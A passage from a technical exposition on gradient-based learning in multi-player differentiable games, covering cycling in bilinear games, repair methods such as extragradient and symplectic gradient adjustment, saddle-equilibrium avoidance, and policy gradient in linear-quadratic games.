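The game is bilinear, meaning that each loss is linear in $x$ for fixed $y$ and linear in $y$ for fixed $x$. The origin is a global Nash equilibrium, because player 1's loss is zero for every $x$ when $y=0$, and player 2's loss is zero for every $y$ when $x=0$. It is the only equilibrium, because player 1 can lower its loss without limit by changing $x$ if $y \neq 0$, and player 2 can do the same by changing $y$ if $x \neq 0$. Each player's loss has zero curvature in that player's own variable, so the equilibrium isn't strict, and the theorem that strict equilibria of zero-sum games attract gradient learners does not apply.

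### Circles in continuous time, spirals with real steps

The game gradient is $\xi = (y, -x)$. With very small steps, the learners approximately follow the differential equation $dw/dt = -\xi(w)$, which here means $dx/dt = -y$ and $dy/dt = x$. Their squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2) = 2x(-y) + 2y(x) = 0,$$

so they go round a circle, once every $2\pi$ units of time. While $y$ is positive, player 1 lowers $x$. Once $x$ is negative, player 2 lowers $y$, and when $y$ turns negative player 1 has to come back. Player 1's loss rises during half of each lap even though player 1 always follows its own gradient.

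Steps of finite size make things worse. One simultaneous update with step $\gamma$ gives

$$(x-\gamma y)^2 + (y+\gamma x)^2 = (1+\gamma^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, about 0.5% per step, and doubles in about 139 steps. A lap takes 63 steps and ends 37% further out than it began. A smaller step slows the spiral but never reverses it. Giving the players different positive step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ doesn't help either. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, point out that the update matrix has determinant $1+\alpha\beta$, so every step enlarges areas. If the players take turns, with player 2 responding to player 1's new position, the determinant is exactly 1. The quantity $x^2 - \gamma xy + y^2$ stays constant, and the pair goes round an ellipse forever.

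### Splitting the Jacobian into a potential part and a rotation

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix in exactly one way. For the game Jacobian,

$$J = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac12(J+J^{\mathsf T}), \qquad A = \tfrac12(J-J^{\mathsf T}).$$

In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) used this split to distinguish two classes of game. If $A$ is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, in which $\xi$ is the gradient of one common function and the players together perform ordinary gradient descent on it. If $S$ is zero everywhere, they call it a **Hamiltonian game**, after the energy-conserving equations of motion in physics.

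A Hamiltonian game conserves $H = \tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$. In any game, the chain rule gives $\nabla H = J^{\mathsf T}\xi$, so $H$ changes along the learners' path at the rate $-\xi^{\mathsf T}J^{\mathsf T}\xi$. This equals $-\xi^{\mathsf T}S\xi$, because $u^{\mathsf T}Au = 0$ for every vector $u$ when $A$ is antisymmetric, and it is zero when $S=0$. In the game $xy$, $J$ has rows $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, so it is antisymmetric, and $H = \tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$ is half the squared distance from the origin.

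Letcher and colleagues give two examples to show that Hamiltonian games are not the same as zero-sum games. The game with losses $x^2+y^2$ and $-(x^2+y^2)$ is zero-sum, but it has the potential $x^2-y^2$, so the gradient dynamics do not rotate. In the game with losses $x(y-b)$ and $-(x-a)y$, the players circle the point $(a,b)$ even though the losses do not sum to zero.

Most games mix the two parts. Letcher and colleagues tested $\ell_1 = \tfrac12x^2+10xy$ and $\ell_2 = \tfrac12y^2-10xy$, where $S$ is the identity and the rotation is ten times as strong. The eigenvalues of $J$ are $1\pm10i$, so gradient descent converges to the equilibrium, but only with step sizes below $2/101$, about 0.02. In their runs, it converged extremely slowly with a step size of 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged fast at 0.1.

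### A non-convex game with an attracting orbit

The circles in the game $xy$ are fragile. Adding $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}x^2$ to player 1's loss, with $\varepsilon$ positive, turns them into inward spirals. A non-convex loss can produce a cycle that survives such changes. Take

$$\ell_1 = \tfrac{1}{12}x^4 - \tfrac12x^2 + xy, \qquad \ell_2 = -xy.$$

These losses don't sum to zero, but subtracting $\tfrac{1}{12}x^4-\tfrac12x^2$ from $\ell_2$ makes them do so without affecting anything player 2 can control. The game therefore has the same equilibria and the same learning process as a zero-sum game. In continuous time the learners follow

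$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - \tfrac13x^3 - y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x.$$

This is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of an electrical circuit that oscillates by itself. Mazumdar and colleagues mention it as an example of gradient learning that ends in a cycle.

The only critical point is the origin. Player 1's own curvature there is $-1$, so player 1 is at a local maximum of its own loss and the game has no local equilibrium at all. The eigenvalues of $J$ at the origin are $-\tfrac12 \pm 0.87i$. Both have negative real part, so learners spiral away from it. They do not escape to infinity, because

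$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12(x^2+y^2) = x^2-\tfrac13x^4,$$

which is positive when $|x|$ is between 0 and $\sqrt3$ and negative when $|x|$ is larger. The learners gain distance on the inner stretches of each lap and lose it on the outer ones. A classical theorem on oscillators of this type (Liénard's) shows that the gains and losses balance on exactly one closed orbit, and that every start except the origin leads to it. On that orbit $x$ swings between about $-2.01$ and $2.01$, and a lap takes about 6.66 units of time.

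The same construction works for any smooth vector field in $n$ dimensions. If we integrate the field's $i$-th component with respect to the $i$-th variable and use the result as player $i$'s loss, the field is the game gradient of an $n$-player game. Gradient learners can therefore behave like any smooth dynamical system. With three players, this includes chaotic systems, and Mazumdar and colleagues give the well-known Lorenz system as an example.

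### Recurrence in hidden bilinear games

A generator and a discriminator compete through their networks' outputs, but each adjusts only its own parameters. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras studied a class of zero-sum games with this structure in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019). In the smallest version, player 1's parameters $\theta$ determine a probability $f(\theta)$, player 2's parameters $\phi$ determine a probability $g(\phi)$, and the players use these probabilities as mixed strategies in a two-by-two game such as matching pennies. The loss is bilinear in $f$ and $g$ but usually not convex in $\theta$ or concave in $\phi$.

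Suppose the two-by-two game has a single equilibrium, at $f=p$ and $g=q$, both strictly between 0 and 1. In continuous time the parameters then move as

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -v\,(g-q)\,\nabla f(\theta), \qquad \frac{d\phi}{dt} = v\,(f-p)\,\nabla g(\phi),$$

where $v$ is a constant that depends on the payoffs. However many parameters player 1 has, $\theta$ always moves parallel to $\nabla f$. It can only slide back and forth along the one curve of steepest ascent through its starting point. The value of $f$ strictly increases along that curve, so it identifies where $\theta$ is. The same holds for $\phi$ and $g$, and the whole process reduces to two numbers. Flokas and colleagues proved that these numbers conserve

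$$\int_p^f \frac{z-p}{\|\nabla f\|^2}\,dz + \int_q^g \frac{z-q}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,dz,$$

with each gradient taken at the point of its curve where the probability equals $z$. If both gradients have length 1, this is half the squared distance from $(p,q)$, as in the game $xy$.

Every "safe" start therefore leads to a periodic orbit, and the learners reach the equilibrium only if they start there. A start is safe if neither player begins at a critical point of its own function and the values $p$ and $q$ both occur on the two curves. From other starts, the learners can get stuck at a local optimum of $f$ or $g$ that has no meaning in the hidden game.

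With more than two moves per player, the orbits need not close. If each move has its own parameters and a sigmoid output (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1), the flow is Poincaré recurrent, meaning that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof changes coordinates so that the flow preserves volume, then uses the conserved quantity to show that trajectories stay in a bounded region. When the learners take finite steps from a safe start, the same quantity never decreases, so they still cannot converge to the equilibrium unless they start there.

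These theorems cover only games with this hidden bilinear form, and an arbitrarily small change to the losses can destroy their orbits, just as it can destroy the circles in $xy$. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) cites a theorem that typical systems have no such orbits. The Van der Pol orbit survives small changes, so it is the more serious obstacle.

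### Four repairs

In the game $xy$ the gradient points along the circle, so a repair has to add something that points inwards.

**Extragradient**, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, takes a trial step, evaluates the gradient there, and applies it at the original point:

$$w_t^+ = w_t - \gamma\,\xi(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma\,\xi(w_t^+).$$

Each player thus responds to where the other is about to be. On $xy$, the squared distance shrinks by the factor $1-\gamma^2+\gamma^4$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the distance falls by about 0.5% a step and halves in 139 steps, whereas under plain gradient descent it grows at about the same rate.

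**Optimistic gradient** saves the second gradient evaluation by extrapolating from the previous one:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma\,\xi(w_t) - \gamma\big(\xi(w_t)-\xi(w_{t-1})\big).$$

**Consensus optimisation** adds the gradient of $H$, so that the players also try to make the game gradient itself small:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma\big(\xi + \lambda J^{\mathsf T}\xi\big).$$

**Symplectic gradient adjustment**, the proposal of Balduzzi and colleagues, keeps only the rotational part of that correction:

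$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma\big(\xi + \lambda A^{\mathsf T}\xi\big).$$

On $xy$, the last two rules are the same because $J=A$. Their correction is $\lambda(x,y)$, which points directly away from the origin, so subtracting it moves $(x,y)$ towards the origin.

| Rule | Change in distance per step on $xy$, at $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient descent | +0.5% |
| Extragradient | −0.5% |
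| Optimistic gradient (after the first few steps) | −0.5% |
| Consensus optimisation, $\lambda = 1$ | −9.4% |
| Symplectic gradient adjustment, $\lambda = 1$ | −9.4% |

The four rules are closely related. For a small step $\gamma$, $\xi(w-\gamma\xi) \approx \xi - \gamma J\xi$, and $-J\xi = A^{\mathsf T}\xi - S\xi$. Extragradient therefore includes the symplectic adjustment with $\lambda = \gamma$, plus the symmetric term $-\gamma S\xi$. Optimistic gradient approximates the same expression. The correction in these two methods is ten times weaker here than in symplectic gradient adjustment only because their $\lambda$ is 0.1 instead of 1.

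Under the stronger rules, the players can no longer learn independently, because the correction for player 1 involves derivatives of player 2's gradient. Letcher and colleagues accept that the adjustment may even make a player act against its own interest, because they use the players to find a stable point.

Shugart and Altschuler found a way to converge with nothing but gradient steps, provided that some of them go backwards. On $xy$, let player 1 use step $h$ and player 2 step $-h$, and then swap the signs. The two updates together multiply both coordinates by $1-h^2$:

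$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & h\\ h & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -h\\ -h & 1\end{pmatrix} = (1-h^2)\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The forward and backward movements cancel to first order, and the remainder is approximately a step of consensus optimisation. A variant of this schedule converges in every smooth game in which $\ell_1$ is convex in $x$ and $\ell_2=-\ell_1$ is convex in $y$ (a convex-concave game), as long as an equilibrium exists. Step sizes provably fail on every bilinear game if they are constant over time, equal for both players or never negative.

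### What the repairs do without convexity

Consensus optimisation can converge to the worst possible point. Letcher and colleagues give both players the loss $-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(x^2+y^2)$, which has its global maximum at the origin. Here $\xi = -\kappa(x,y)$ and $J = -\kappa I$, so

$$\xi + \lambda J^{\mathsf T}\xi = \kappa(\lambda\kappa-1)\,(x,y).$$

If $\lambda\kappa$ exceeds 1, this vector points away from the origin. The players step against it, so they move uphill to the maximum, and the gradient shrinks as they approach. The symplectic adjustment avoids this mistake because $A=0$ in a potential game, which reduces the rule to gradient descent.

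The adjusted rule can fail in a similar way when repulsion is weak and rotation is strong. With losses $-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}x^2-xy$ and $-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}y^2+xy$, the origin is a local maximum of each player's loss in that player's own variable, yet the rule converges to it whenever $\lambda>\varepsilon$. To prevent this, Letcher and colleagues choose the sign of $\lambda$ from the sign of $(\xi\cdot\nabla H)(A^{\mathsf T}\xi\cdot\nabla H)$. The first factor equals $\xi^{\mathsf T}S\xi$, which is negative here, and the second is positive, so $\lambda$ becomes negative and pushes the players away from the origin.

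The same danger arises in the Van der Pol game. Near the origin, the symplectic adjustment with $\lambda=1$ replaces $J$ by a matrix with eigenvalues $0.5\pm1.32i$. Nearby learners then converge to the origin instead of cycling, even though player 1 is at a local maximum of its own loss there. Consensus optimisation with $\lambda=1$ has the same effect. Extragradient moves away from the origin at every step size $\gamma$, because each step multiplies the squared size of a small spiral by $1+\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^4$, which exceeds 1.

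Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* that, for small steps and under mild conditions, every stable point of plain gradient descent is also stable under optimistic gradient descent, which in some games has additional stable points. The stable points of plain gradient descent include all the local min-max solutions. So a rule that converges more often may also converge to more points that are not equilibria.

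Hsieh and colleagues showed how little success on $xY$ proves about nearby games.

 They add a small non-convex term for player 2, so that player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises

$$xy + \varepsilon\big(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\big).$$

For small $\varepsilon$, this game has an attracting cycle near the circle of radius 1.15. With noisy gradients and steps that shrink over time, plain gradient descent, extragradient and optimistic gradient all converge to the cycle with high probability if they start close to it. The inward correction in extragradient is proportional to the step size, so it vanishes as the steps shrink, while the effect of the $\varepsilon$ term remains. With a fixed step larger than about $\varepsilon$, extragradient can settle at the origin, but player 2 is then at a local maximum of its own loss. Letcher's impossibility paper gives a single game in which all these methods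 fail.

A second example from Hsieh and colleagues has an attracting critical point near $(0.08, 0.41)$, with a repelling cycle around it and an attracting cycle further out. Learners that start outside the repelling cycle are very unlikely to cross it. They call the critical point desirable, although it isn't a local equilibrium, because player 2's own curvature there is about $-0.37$. They leave open whether such cycles occur in the training of large networks.

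The early evidence from networks is small in scale. Letcher and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on points from 16 Gaussian clusters arranged in a four-by-four grid. The generator and discriminator each had six layers of 384 units. Under simultaneous gradient descent, the generator covered only some of the clusters and later hopped between them. With the symplectic adjustment, it learned the whole grid within 8,000 iterations, and consensus optimisation did about as well. The researchers chose the learning rates by visually inspecting the results at iteration 8,000. The test shows that the symplectic adjustment can help real networks, but it doesn't show how often the adjustment helps.

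### Averaging the iterates

The average position on a circle is its centre, so learners that never approach the equilibrium of $xy$ may still find it on average. In convex-concave games this works in general. Let $f$ be player 1's loss and $-f$ player 2's, let both strategy sets be convex and bounded, and return any player that steps outside its set to the nearest allowed point. Convexity in each player's own strategy gives, for any fixed profile $w=(x,y)$,

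$$f(x_t,y)-f(x,y_t) \le \xi(w_t)\cdot(w_t-w).$$

Each gradient step changes the squared distance to $w$ by at most $-2\gamma\,\xi(w_t)\cdot(w_t-w)+\gamma^2\|\xi(w_t)\|^2$. Summing over $T$ steps bounds the average of the right-hand side by $D^2/(2\gamma T)+\gamma G^2/2$, where $D$ is the diameter of the set of profiles and $G$ the largest gradient norm. Convexity then enters a second time: the loss at an average strategy is at most the average loss. For the average profile $(\bar x,\bar y)$ this yields

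$$f(\bar x,y)-f(x,\bar y) \le \frac{D^2}{2\gamma T}+\frac{\gamma G^2}{2}.$$

The largest value of the left-hand side over all $x$ and $y$ is the exploitability of the average profile. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the exploitability shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so reaching an accuracy of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. Nemirovski (2004) showed that averaged extragradient needs only about $1/\epsilon$ steps, and *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) reviews this result.

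Without convexity, the average of good strategies can be a bad strategy. The Van der Pol orbit is symmetric about the origin, so its average is the origin. Player 1's loss there is 0, and moving to $x=\sqrt3$ or $x=-\sqrt3$ would lower it to $-0.75$. Averaging also fails in the examples of Hsieh and colleagues, where the averages converge to points that are not critical. Shugart and Altschuler call the averaged iterates of generative adversarial networks "nonsensical models".

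Averaging the networks' outputs is different from averaging their weights. In the two-move hidden games, Flokas and colleagues proved that the time averages of the probabilities $f$ and $g$ converge to the equilibrium values $p$ and $q$. To use this result, a player would store its past networks and draw one at random for each game, which is a mixed strategy. This method fails on the Van der Pol orbit. Player 2's average position there is zero, so player 1's best replies are $\sqrt3$ and $-\sqrt3$, but player 1 spends most of its time at other positions.

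### Conditions that guarantee convergence

Convergence proofs for non-convex games replace convexity with another condition, such as gradient domination, which requires a player's gradient to be large whenever its loss is well above the best it could achieve. Any critical point is then a global best reply, as in a convex game. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* lists proofs that learners reach a min-max solution if gradient domination holds for both players, and a critical point if it holds for one.

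Another is the Minty condition. It requires a point $w^*$ such that $\xi(w)\cdot(w-w^*)\ge0$ for every $w$, so that following the gradient never leads away from $w^*$ to first order. The game $xy$ satisfies it with equality. The weak Minty condition allows some movement away:

$$\xi(w)\cdot(w-w^*) \ge -\eta\,\|\xi(w)\|^2.$$

Cycles are possible whenever $\eta$ has to be positive, and *Escaping limit cycles* (2023) constructs polynomial examples with two cycles. Extragradient can still converge if $\eta$ is small compared with $1/L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\xi$. *Extragradient Method for $(L_0, L_1)$-Lipschitz Root-finding Problems* (2025) extends this to games where the Lipschitz constant may grow with the size of the gradient, but only for learners that start close enough to the solution.

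The Van der Pol game satisfies the weak condition only for $\eta\ge1$. Such values must be too large to guarantee that extragradient converges, since it never does in this game. The nearly bilinear game of Hsieh and colleagues satisfies the condition with $\eta=\varepsilon$. Extragradient can converge in that game, but to a point that is not an equilibrium, so the condition concerns critical points and does not establish whether the players want to stay at them.

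The strongest recent result drops both conditions. Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, turn the game back into a problem with a single loss. Let player 1 minimise $F(x,y)$ and player 2 maximise it. They measure how much player 2 could gain by moving to a nearby $v$, with a charge for distance:

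$$\mathcal G(x,y) = \max_v\Big\{F(x,v)-\tfrac p2\|v-y\|^2\Big\}-F(x,y).$$

If $p$ exceeds the Lipschitz constant of $F$'s gradient, the inner problem is easy to solve, and $\mathcal G$ is zero exactly when player 2's gradient is zero. The method then runs gradient descent on $F+\rho\,\mathcal G$ in both variables, with a large fixed $\rho$. Each step decreases this function, so the method cannot cycle. It finds a point with $\|\xi\|$ of order $\epsilon$ in about $1/\epsilon^2$ gradient evaluations, which matches the rate for a single learner up to a logarithmic factor.

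The proof requires the region where $F+\rho\,\mathcal G$ is low to be bounded. It also requires a regularity condition near the points where player 2's gradient is zero, which holds if player 2's curvature matrix has no zero eigenvalue at those points. The eigenvalues may have either sign, so player 2 may end at a minimum of the function it is trying to maximise. In one of the paper's examples, the method may return the origin, where $F=0$, although player 2 could raise $F$ to 12.5 with a larger move. The theorem does not cover the game $xy$, because player 2's curvature is zero everywhere.

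## Equilibria that gradient learners avoid: a shared loss and linear-quadratic control

In the game $xy$, learners circle an equilibrium that isn't strict. They can also move away from a strict equilibrium, even when the players have the same loss.

### Two players with one loss

Let player 1 choose $x$, let player 2 choose $y$, and let both minimise

$$\ell(x,y) = \tfrac12x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2.$$

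When $y=0$ the loss is $\tfrac12x^2$, so player 1 does best at $x=0$. The same holds for player 2 when $x=0$, so the origin is a global Nash equilibrium. Each player's own curvature is 1, so the equilibrium is strict. It is also the only one, because the best replies $x=-2y$ and $y=-2x$ agree only at the origin. The game gradient and Jacobian are

$$\xi = \begin{pmatrix} x+2y\\ 2x+y\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

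The eigenvalues of $J$ are 3, along the direction $(1,1)$, and $-1$, along $(1,-1)$, so the origin is a strict saddle. At $x=t$, $y=-t$ the loss is $-t^2$, so both players gain if they move together along $(1,-1)$, though neither gains by moving alone.

With $\gamma=0.1$, each step multiplies $x+y$ by 0.7 and $x-y$ by 1.1. Learners that start at $(0.01, 0)$ are near $(1.04,-1.04)$ after 56 steps. They keep moving outwards forever, because this loss has no lower bound.

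Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, give a shared loss that does have a minimum:

$$\ell(x,y) = (x-1)^2(y+1)^2+(x+1)^2(y-1)^2.$$

For fixed $y$, the loss is an upward-opening parabola in $x$ with its minimum at $2y/(1+y^2)$, and the same holds with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. The game has three global equilibria. Both players have loss 0 at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and loss 2 at the origin. The origin is a strict saddle because the eigenvalues of $J$ there are 12 and $-4$. Simultaneous descent on a shared loss is ordinary gradient descent, so with small steps almost every starting point leads to one of the two better equilibria.

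### Saddle avoidance with several losses

This can also happen when the players have different losses. Mazumdar and colleagues proved a version of the saddle theorem for any number of players. It assumes that the losses are twice continuously differentiable, that the norm of $J$ never exceeds some number $L$, and that every player's step size is below $1/L$. Simultaneous gradient descent then converges to strict saddles only from a set of starting profiles of measure zero. The proof is the stable manifold argument for a single learner, which does not need $J$ to be symmetric. Even if the players draw their start at random from a tiny ball around a saddle equilibrium, they converge to it with probability zero.

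If two players have one variable each, different step sizes can't make a saddle equilibrium attracting, because the determinant of $J$ is negative there and the step sizes don't change its sign. With more variables, the determinant can be positive at a saddle, and the ratio of the step sizes may then matter.

Learners usually estimate their gradients from samples. Mazumdar and colleagues extended the theorem to gradient estimates that are correct on average and have bounded variance. The step sizes $\gamma_t$ must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, and the learners must stay in a bounded region. The noise must also have some component in every direction, since otherwise the learners could stay on the thin surface that leads into the saddle. Under these conditions, learners converge to a strict saddle with probability zero.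 In these games, the same noise that helps a single learner escape unwanted saddles pushes players away from equilibria.

### Potential games

In a potential game, $\xi$ is the gradient of one function $\phi$, and $J$ is the Hessian of $\phi$. At an attracting point, all eigenvalues of this symmetric matrix are positive, so $v^{\mathsf T}Jv>0$ for every nonzero vector $v$. If $v$ changes only player $i$'s variables, this means that player $i$'s own curvature is positive in that direction. Every attracting point of a potential game is therefore a strict local Nash equilibrium.

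Every local minimum of $\phi$ is a local equilibrium, but some local equilibria are saddles of $\phi$, as the shared loss above shows. The equilibrium test covers only vectors $v$ that change a single player's variables, so $\phi$ may still curve downward when several players move at once.

Mazumdar and colleagues used these facts to derive a convergence guarantee. In a typical potential game, meaning one without degenerate critical points like the one in $x^3$, if the learners converge, they almost surely reach a local minimum of $\phi$, which is a local equilibrium. They can run off to infinity, but they can't cycle or behave chaotically. The players don't need to know $\phi$ or even that it exists, because each player's gradient of its own loss is the matching part of the gradient of $\phi$.

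### Is it a failure to miss such a point?

Letcher and colleagues think that learners should avoid these equilibria. In their example, two players share the loss $xy$. The origin is a global equilibrium, because when one player plays zero, the loss is zero whatever the other does. But the eigenvalues of $J$ there are 1 and $-1$, and the players could lower their loss without limit by moving in opposite directions. Letcher and colleagues call the origin an undesirable saddle point and conclude that local Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for a learning algorithm. Their target is "stable fixed points", which are critical points where $J$ is invertible and $J+J^{\mathsf T}$ has no negative eigenvalue. Some stable fixed points are not equilibria.

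Mazumdar and colleagues agree in part. They write that avoiding saddle equilibria in a potential game is "not necessarily a bad result", since the learners reach another local equilibrium that is a local minimum of $\phi$. When the players' losses differ and there is no potential, they treat avoidance as a defect.

I think the argument against these equilibria depends on the players having the same loss, and that a common potential isn't enough. Hmm.

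To see why, keep the potential $\phi = \tfrac12x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2$ from the opening example, but give the players the losses

$$\ell_1 = \phi + 3y^2, \qquad \ell_2 = \phi+3x^2.$$

The terms added to each player's loss depend only on the other player's variable, so the game gradient is unchanged and the learners follow the same paths. But both losses are now positive everywhere except at the origin, so the origin is the best profile for both players, and missing this equilibrium is plainly a failure. Gradient learners still leave it because each player's gradient omits the harm that its own move does to the other player. By the time they reach $(1.04,-1.04)$, each has a loss of about 2.2, and both losses keep growing.

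### Two controllers steering one system

Linear-quadratic games are a standard test case in control theory. Several players steer one system whose state $z$ is a list of numbers, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. With two players, the state evolves as

$$z(t+1) = Az(t)+B_1u_1(t)+B_2u_2(t),$$

where $u_i(t)$ is player $i$'s control at time $t$. Player $i$'s loss is the expected total of a quadratic cost:

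$$\ell_i = \mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(z(t)^{\mathsf T}Q_i\,z(t)+u_i(t)^{\mathsf T}R_i\,u_i(t)\Big).$$

The $Q_i$ term penalises states away from zero, and the $R_i$ term penalises effort. The players may disagree about which parts of the state matter.

Each player uses a linear rule, $u_i = -K_iz$, and its strategy is the matrix of gains $K_i$. **Policy gradient** is gradient descent on the parameters of a rule for acting, so here each player repeatedly adjusts $K_i$ against the gradient of $\ell_i$. With these rules, the dynamics become $z(t+1)=\bar Az(t)$, where $\bar A = A-B_1K_1-B_2K_2$. The gains are stabilising if every eigenvalue of $\bar A$ has absolute value below 1, and the losses are then finite.

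The smallest case can be solved by hand. Let the state be a single number that starts at 1, with

$$z(t+1) = 2.5\,z(t)+u_1(t)+u_2(t),$$

and let player $i$ pay $0.5z^2+u_i^2$ at each step. With gains $k_1$ and $k_2$, each step multiplies the state by $c = 2.5-k_1-k_2$. Summing the geometric series gives

$$\ell_i = \frac{0.5+k_i^2}{1-c^2} \qquad\text{for } |c|<1.$$

At $k_1=k_2=1$ we have $c=0.5$, and each player has a loss of 2. This is a global Nash equilibrium. The Jacobian there is

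$$J = \begin{pmatrix}8&8.89\\8.89&8\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 16.89 and $-0.89$, so the equilibrium is a strict saddle. If player 2 raises its gain slightly, the state settles faster and player 1 prefers to do less. Player 2 then has a reason to do still more.

This game has two other equilibria, in which one player has a gain of 1.83 and the other 0.27. Both attract gradient learners, and almost every starting point near the equal equilibrium leads to one of them. The player with the larger gain ends up with a loss of 4.57 and the other with 0.68. Their total loss is 5.25, compared with 4 at the equal equilibrium.

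### Not convex, but without false equilibria

With a single state variable, each player's loss is convex in its own gain. With three, it need not be. In an example from Chao and Etesami, $A$ and the control matrices are identity matrices, and player 2's gain matrix is also the identity, so $\bar A=-K_1$. Two of player 1's possible strategies give

$$\bar A = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&10\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{or}\quad \bar A = \begin{pmatrix}0&10&0\\0&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

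Either matrix brings every state to exactly zero within three steps. The strategy halfway between the two gives the average of these matrices, which has an eigenvalue of $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, so the state grows without bound and the loss is infinite. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex function that is finite at two points is also finite between them.

Rosen's theorem therefore doesn't apply. Even so, these games have no critical points that are not equilibria, as Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, proved. Their theorem covers all stabilising gains, provided that the initial states vary in every direction. The formula for the gradient shows why it holds:

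$$\nabla_i\ell_i = 2\,\big(R_iK_i-B_i^{\mathsf T}P_i\bar A\big)\,\Sigma_K, \qquad \Sigma_K = \mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^\infty z(t)z(t)^{\mathsf T}.$$

Here $P_i$ is the matrix for which $z^{\mathsf T}P_iz$ equals player $i$'s total cost from state $z$ onwards. If the initial states vary in every direction, $\Sigma_K$ is invertible, so the gradient is zero only if the bracket is zero.

The bracket measures how player $i$'s future cost would change if the player changed its control for one step and then returned to its usual rule. If the bracket is zero, no such one-step change lowers the cost in any state. By a standard result in dynamic programming, the rule is then optimal against the other players' rules. If this holds for every player, the profile is a global Nash equilibrium.

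Control engineers can compute these equilibria by solving coupled matrix equations (Riccati equations). If policy gradient fails to find one, the reason isn't that no equilibrium exists or that the algorithm settled at a point that isn't an equilibrium.

With one controller, policy gradient does not fail. Fazel, Ge and colleagues proved in 2018 that it converges to the optimal gains, although the loss is not convex. Their proof uses gradient domination, in the form

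$$\|\nabla\ell(K)\|^2\ge2\mu\,\big(\ell(K)-\ell^*\big),$$

where $\ell^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $\mu$ is a positive constant. Combining this with the descent inequality at $\gamma=1/L$ shows that every step multiplies the remaining gap $\ell-\ell^*$ by at most $1-\mu/L$. With two controllers, each still faces a problem of this kind at every moment, but the other controller's steps keep changing the problem.

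### How often policy gradient avoids the equilibrium

The Jacobian has no simple formula when the state has several variables, so Mazumdar and colleagues searched for saddle equilibria numerically. They used two state variables and one control per player, which gives each player two gains to learn. They drew the four entries of $A$ uniformly between 0 and 1. (About half of such systems are unstable if neither player acts.) The other matrices were

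$$B_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad B_2=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad Q_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad Q_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&q\end{pmatrix},$$

with $R_1=0.01$ and $R_2=r$. In one set of runs they varied $r$ between 0 and 1 with $q=0.01$, and in another they varied $q$ between 0 and 1 with $r=0.1$.

For each setting, they drew 1,000 matrices $A$, computed a global equilibrium for each game, and checked the eigenvalues of $J$ there. At every value of $q$ and $r$, the equilibrium was a strict saddle in at least 5% of the games. The highest share was about 25%, at $r\approx0.35$ and $q=0.01$.

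These percentages describe a family of games with a strong built-in conflict. Player 1 cares a hundred times as much about the second state variable as about the first. When $q$ is small, player 2 cares mostly about the first, but its control acts directly only on the second, so to influence the first it has to move the variable that player 1 wants to hold at zero. The results show that saddle equilibria are easy to find in such games, but give little evidence of how common they are in linear-quadratic games generally.

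In the 2020 paper, Mazumdar and colleagues repeated the search with $B_2$ replaced by $(b,1)$, where $b$ is a new parameter. With $q=0.01$, $r=0.1$ and $b$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, they found no saddle equilibria. They suggest that some system structures may allow stronger guarantees. But this finding is hard to reconcile with the earlier runs, which cover the case $b=0$ and in which at least 5% of games had a saddle equilibrium. A small change in $b$ should change the eigenvalues only slightly. One of the reported parameter values may be a misprint.

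The same paper followed the learners in two of the games with saddle equilibria. Both had $b=0$, $r=0.01$ and $q=0.147$, and differed only in $A$:

| | Rows of $A$ | Eigenvalues of $J$ at the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | (0.588, 0.028), (0.570, 0.056) | 10.88, 2.02, −0.21, −0.06 |
| Game 2 | (0.511, 0.064), (0.533, 0.993) | 9.76, 0.54, −0.01 ± 0.08i |

The players started within 0.25 of the equilibrium and used a step size of 0.05. In both games they moved away and settled into a limit cycle, reaching the same cycle from different starts. Overshooting does not explain this, because the step size is well below the value of about 0.18 at which the largest eigenvalue would cause it. The departure can be slow, with the fastest-growing part of the displacement doubling about every 66 steps in game 1 and on the order of every thousand steps in game 2.

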